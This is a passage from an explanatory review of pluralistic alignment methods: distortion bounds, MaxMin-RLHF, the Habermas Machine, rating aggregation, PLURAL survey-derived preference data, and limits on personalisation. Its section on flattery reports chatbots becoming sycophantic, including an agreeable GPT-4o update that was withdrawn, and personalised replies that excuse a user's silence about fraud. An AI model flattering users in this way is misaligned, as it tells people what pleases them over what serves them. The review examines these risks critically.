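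Ranking replies by the bottom of their range resembles protecting the worst-off group. In the grieving example, this would favour B if the model had learned the correct ranges, and the developer wouldn't need to know who belongs to which group. However, the formula treats the scores of A and B as independent, so it can't represent that the people who dislike A are the ones who like C. The experiment also combined two sets of instructions, which probably conflict more sharply than most people's values do.

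### How bad can the average outcome be?

Choosing A gives the example's users an average satisfaction of 0.36 when 0.52 was possible, a ratio of 1.44. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study a training method's distortion, the worst such ratio it can produce in any population. They assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter β for how reliably people choose the reply they value more. When β is high, choices show clearly which reply a person prefers but little about how much they prefer it.

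Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves a ratio of about β/2, the best that any method can guarantee. It predicts which of two replies people would prefer, then looks for a chatbot whose replies would win at least half of all comparisons with any rival's. RLHF's ratio is worse, and it becomes exponentially worse when training must keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour. If the developer does not draw the replies for comparison independently from the same distribution, RLHF's ratio has no upper limit.

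These are worst cases, and typical results may be much better. NLHF doesn't always improve on RLHF. In the example, NLHF would also choose A, because A beats both alternatives, and it would still choose A after the developer added the clumsy version of B. A method with good average results can still leave one group badly off, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for separate groups.

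### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst. They first prove that a chatbot trained on one pooled reward must fall short of the best chatbot for a particular group by at least an amount proportional to

ε(1 − η),

where ε measures how much the group's preferences stand out from everyone else's and η is the group's share of the data. The shortfall is therefore largest for small, distinctive groups. The researchers call this an impossibility result, but the comparison is with a chatbot made for that group alone. Any single chatbot will disappoint somebody by that standard, including one trained with their method.

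The method first sorts users into a chosen number of groups and trains a reward model for each. To do this, it assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats both steps until the groups stabilise. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's average.

For the main experiments, GPT-4 played users from two groups with different preferences. The researchers first trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the groups:

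| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A ratio of 2:1 was already enough to reduce the predictions for the minority to about the level of guessing.

The sorting stage then placed every simulated user in the right group within four rounds. In 56% to 60% of comparisons across three pairs of groups, GPT-4 judged that the finished max-min chatbots suited the minority better than the original model did. With a single reward trained on a 10:1 mixture of the two groups, the figure was 45% to 46%. But the max-min chatbots seem to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so a fairer comparison is a single reward trained on a 1:1 mixture, which reached 52% to 54%. The remaining advantage is modest, and the test used only 50 prompts.

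Real users may not divide neatly into two groups, and the rule gives a tiny group as much influence as a large one. If the second group in the grieving example made up 1% of users, the rule would still choose B, even though the other 99% would prefer A.

It is also unclear how to identify the worst-off group from preference data. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding ten points to all of one group's scores changes no predictions but can stop that group from having the lowest reward. A developer could set the score of the original chatbot's average reply to zero for every group, so that the rule protects whichever group has gained least. This is sensible, but it assumes that the original chatbot served every group equally well. On the practical side, *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a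 lot of compute.

### The Habermas Machine

A developer can also look for a reply that more people would accept, instead of choosing from a fixed set. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, which does this for political discussion. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view. A personalised reward model then uses each member's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts.

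The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts in pairs. If one draft beats every other by a majority, it wins. Otherwise the rule uses chains of victories from one draft to another to find the draft with the strongest support. The participants see the leading drafts, rank them and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these to produce revised statements, and the participants vote again.

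Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The voting rule does little to protect minorities. In the grieving example, if three members of a five-person group had the first group's preferences and two had the second's, A would win both contests by three votes to two. Any protection has to come from drafts that include the minority's view and from the round of criticism, which lets people correct a bad prediction but has no equivalent in an ordinary chatbot conversation.

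### Whose ratings, and in what form?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how choices about real ratings affect the model trained on them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to respond as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Raters disagreed at least slightly in about 85% of cases.

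Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. The paper describes men as rating responses "18% less toxic", which makes the gap sound larger than it is. If 50% of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

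The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models on different versions of the ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the new answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

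GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' than to others', so its scores don't show that some groups give better feedback. The scores matched those of two experts 85% of the time, but the comparison covered only 50 answers. A better test of a model trained on Black participants' ratings would be to ask Black participants to judge its answers.

How the researchers processed the ratings had larger effects. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

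| What varied | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| Scale | Three points | −0.225 |
| Scale | Two points, neutral ratings removed | −0.198 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Disagreement | Use the average | −0.229 |
| Disagreement | Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Disagreement | Use one rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Disagreement | Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

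Participants always used the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their ratings to shorter scales afterwards. The comparison therefore shows what is lost by discarding detail. People who see only two options might answer differently.

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority rating. Ali and colleagues interpret this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. But keeping every rating also provides more data, 5,475 toxicity ratings rather than one label for each of 1,761 answers. Requiring unanimity probably left only about 260 answers, so its poor result is unsurprising.

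Comparing the average rating with the majority rating is fairer because both give one label per answer, and the average did much better. One likely reason is that an answer had only three raters on average. If three raters choose 1, 3 and 5, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random, which would explain why the majority rating did barely better than a randomly chosen rater. Averaging those ratings to 3 uses all three judgements but hides the disagreement. The experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding ratings, but much weaker evidence that the trained models represented minority views.

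Training for two values at once also weakened the improvement in one of them. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.243 when the training data contained only toxicity judgements, but by 0.159 when it also contained judgements of emotional awareness. Emotional awareness improved by about 0.08 with or without the toxicity judgements.

### Turning survey answers into preference pairs

Ratings of AI answers are scarce in most countries, but surveys of values cover much of the world. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) convert survey data into ratings of AI answers. They start from the Integrated Values Survey, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries, and keep 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do, dropping questions about personal habits and about how the world is. The released dataset represents 100 people from each of 20 countries, chosen to match the national mix of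 age, sex and education.

For each person and group of questions, a language model receives the person's demographics and answers. It then writes a realistic request for advice, one reply that fits the answers, and another that takes a contrasting position. A second step expands both replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer. This produces about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs, all in English.

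To check that the synthetic replies preserved national differences, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the synthetic replies, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the 78% may come from national details the language models added when given the demographics.

Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate Llama model for each of the five countries and tested each model on 900 dilemmas. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, such as how much they favour long-term planning, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's results in GLOBE, a separate study of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India), while telling the untrained model the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to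 6.3%. In another comparison for India, synthetic data based on invented personas reduced the error by 7.0% and the same amount of PLURAL data reduced it by 18.1%, which suggests that the real survey answers matter.

The researchers also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan and asked them which of two answers was more typical of values in their country. One group compared the PLURAL models' answers with the untrained model's, and the other compared them with answers from models trained on Community Alignment. The table gives the estimated probability of choosing the PLURAL model's answer.

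| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Community Alignment model | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

The results for Brazil and the overall result against Community Alignment are not statistically significant. The researchers also chose the 36 prompts on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the advantage would probably be smaller on everyday prompts. The evaluators didn't say which answer they agreed with or would prefer to receive, and a Japanese evaluator could call an answer typical of Japan but still dislike it.

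The trained models also differed much less than the countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the GLOBE profiles. Training on only the preferred replies kept 30%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from a change that brought the model closer to all five countries. Having Japanese evaluators judge the model trained for India would help show how much of the improvement is specific to Japan, much as swapped histories are used to test personalised reward models.

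### Letting behaviour vary by user

A developer who can tell the two groups in the grieving example apart doesn't need a compromise. Giving A to the first group and C to the second produces an average satisfaction of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.76, higher than any single reply can achieve. But if the system assigns people to the wrong group with probability e, the average falls to

0.76 − 0.64e.

This beats giving everyone C only if the system is right more than 62.5% of the time. At 65%, average satisfaction is 0.54, barely above C's 0.52. A member of the second group whom the system misclassifies gets A and a satisfaction of 0, whereas B would have given everyone at least 0.4. Such mistakes may be common, since personal weights often add little or nothing to a shared model's predictions.

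A developer can condition a chatbot on a user in several ways. The simplest is to put the user's profile or value scores in the prompt. The developer can also generate several replies and use a personalised reward model to pick one, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. A third method is to train the chatbot on many users' rewards, with each user's profile as part of the input, so that it learns to respond to new profiles. All three methods usually aim for replies that the user is predicted to like, which creates risks even if the predictions are accurate.

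### Flattery, reinforcement and private beliefs

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. A personalised reward model makes this bias worse because it contains more information about those views. When a user who values loyalty asks whether to report a colleague's fraud, the reply with the highest predicted rating may be one that excuses her silence, even if she would regret taking the advice.

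A model can learn to flatter users even without individual reward models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. It later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

Personalisation can also reinforce the views a person already has. If the churchgoer receives only religious replies, she has less chance to consider other ways of thinking about grief. The system also stops learning how much she wants religious content, because it never offers her anything else. An early mistake in her profile could then persist for years. Occasionally showing her a contrasting reply would help with both problems, although she might reasonably object to one while she is grieving.

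A profile can also reveal beliefs that the user never mentioned. For example, clustering value profiles built from OpinionQA largely separated liberals from conservatives without using anyone's stated ideology. A learned vector may contain the same information in a form that neither the user nor the developer can read. EU data protection law specially protects data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, but a developer may not know that a vector reveals them.

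### Limits on personalisation

In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose limits at three levels. The law sets restrictions that nobody can switch off, the company adds its own, and users can adjust the system within those bounds.

For a reward model, this means choosing the reply with the highest personal score among those that pass the fixed rules. Subtracting a penalty for harmful content would be weaker, because a high enough personal score could outweigh the penalty.

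Fixed rules also depend on value judgements. PLURAL turns a survey respondent's belief that men have more right to a job than women into replies that defend it. A rule against such replies would protect women from discriminatory advice, but it would also stop the system from representing the respondent. Agarwal and colleagues found that training barely changed the models' answers on gender equality, and suspect that existing safety training is one reason. The study of US and German raters suggests that men and women would set slightly different limits on toxicity. Fixed rules therefore still require combining people's judgements, but on fewer questions, which a developer or legislature can debate openly.

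Another possible limit is to personalise advice but not facts. Someone who values individual liberty and someone who puts the community first could receive different arguments about compulsory vaccination but the same figures for side effects. This is hard to do because a chatbot can mislead people through the facts it selects. On contested public questions, it may be safer to give everyone the same range of reasonable views, an approach called Overton pluralism.

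Profiles that users can read and edit address the risk of hidden inferences more directly. The churchgoer could delete a line about her politics or switch off personalisation for medical questions. The system would reveal less about her if it stored only which of a few shared profiles fits her best.

But editing doesn't prevent flattery, since a user can ask for agreement in her own profile. A developer could instead ask users weeks later whether the advice helped, and train on their answers. This would reward the system less for pleasing people in the moment, but many users would not respond, and some would still approve of bad advice because it matched their views.
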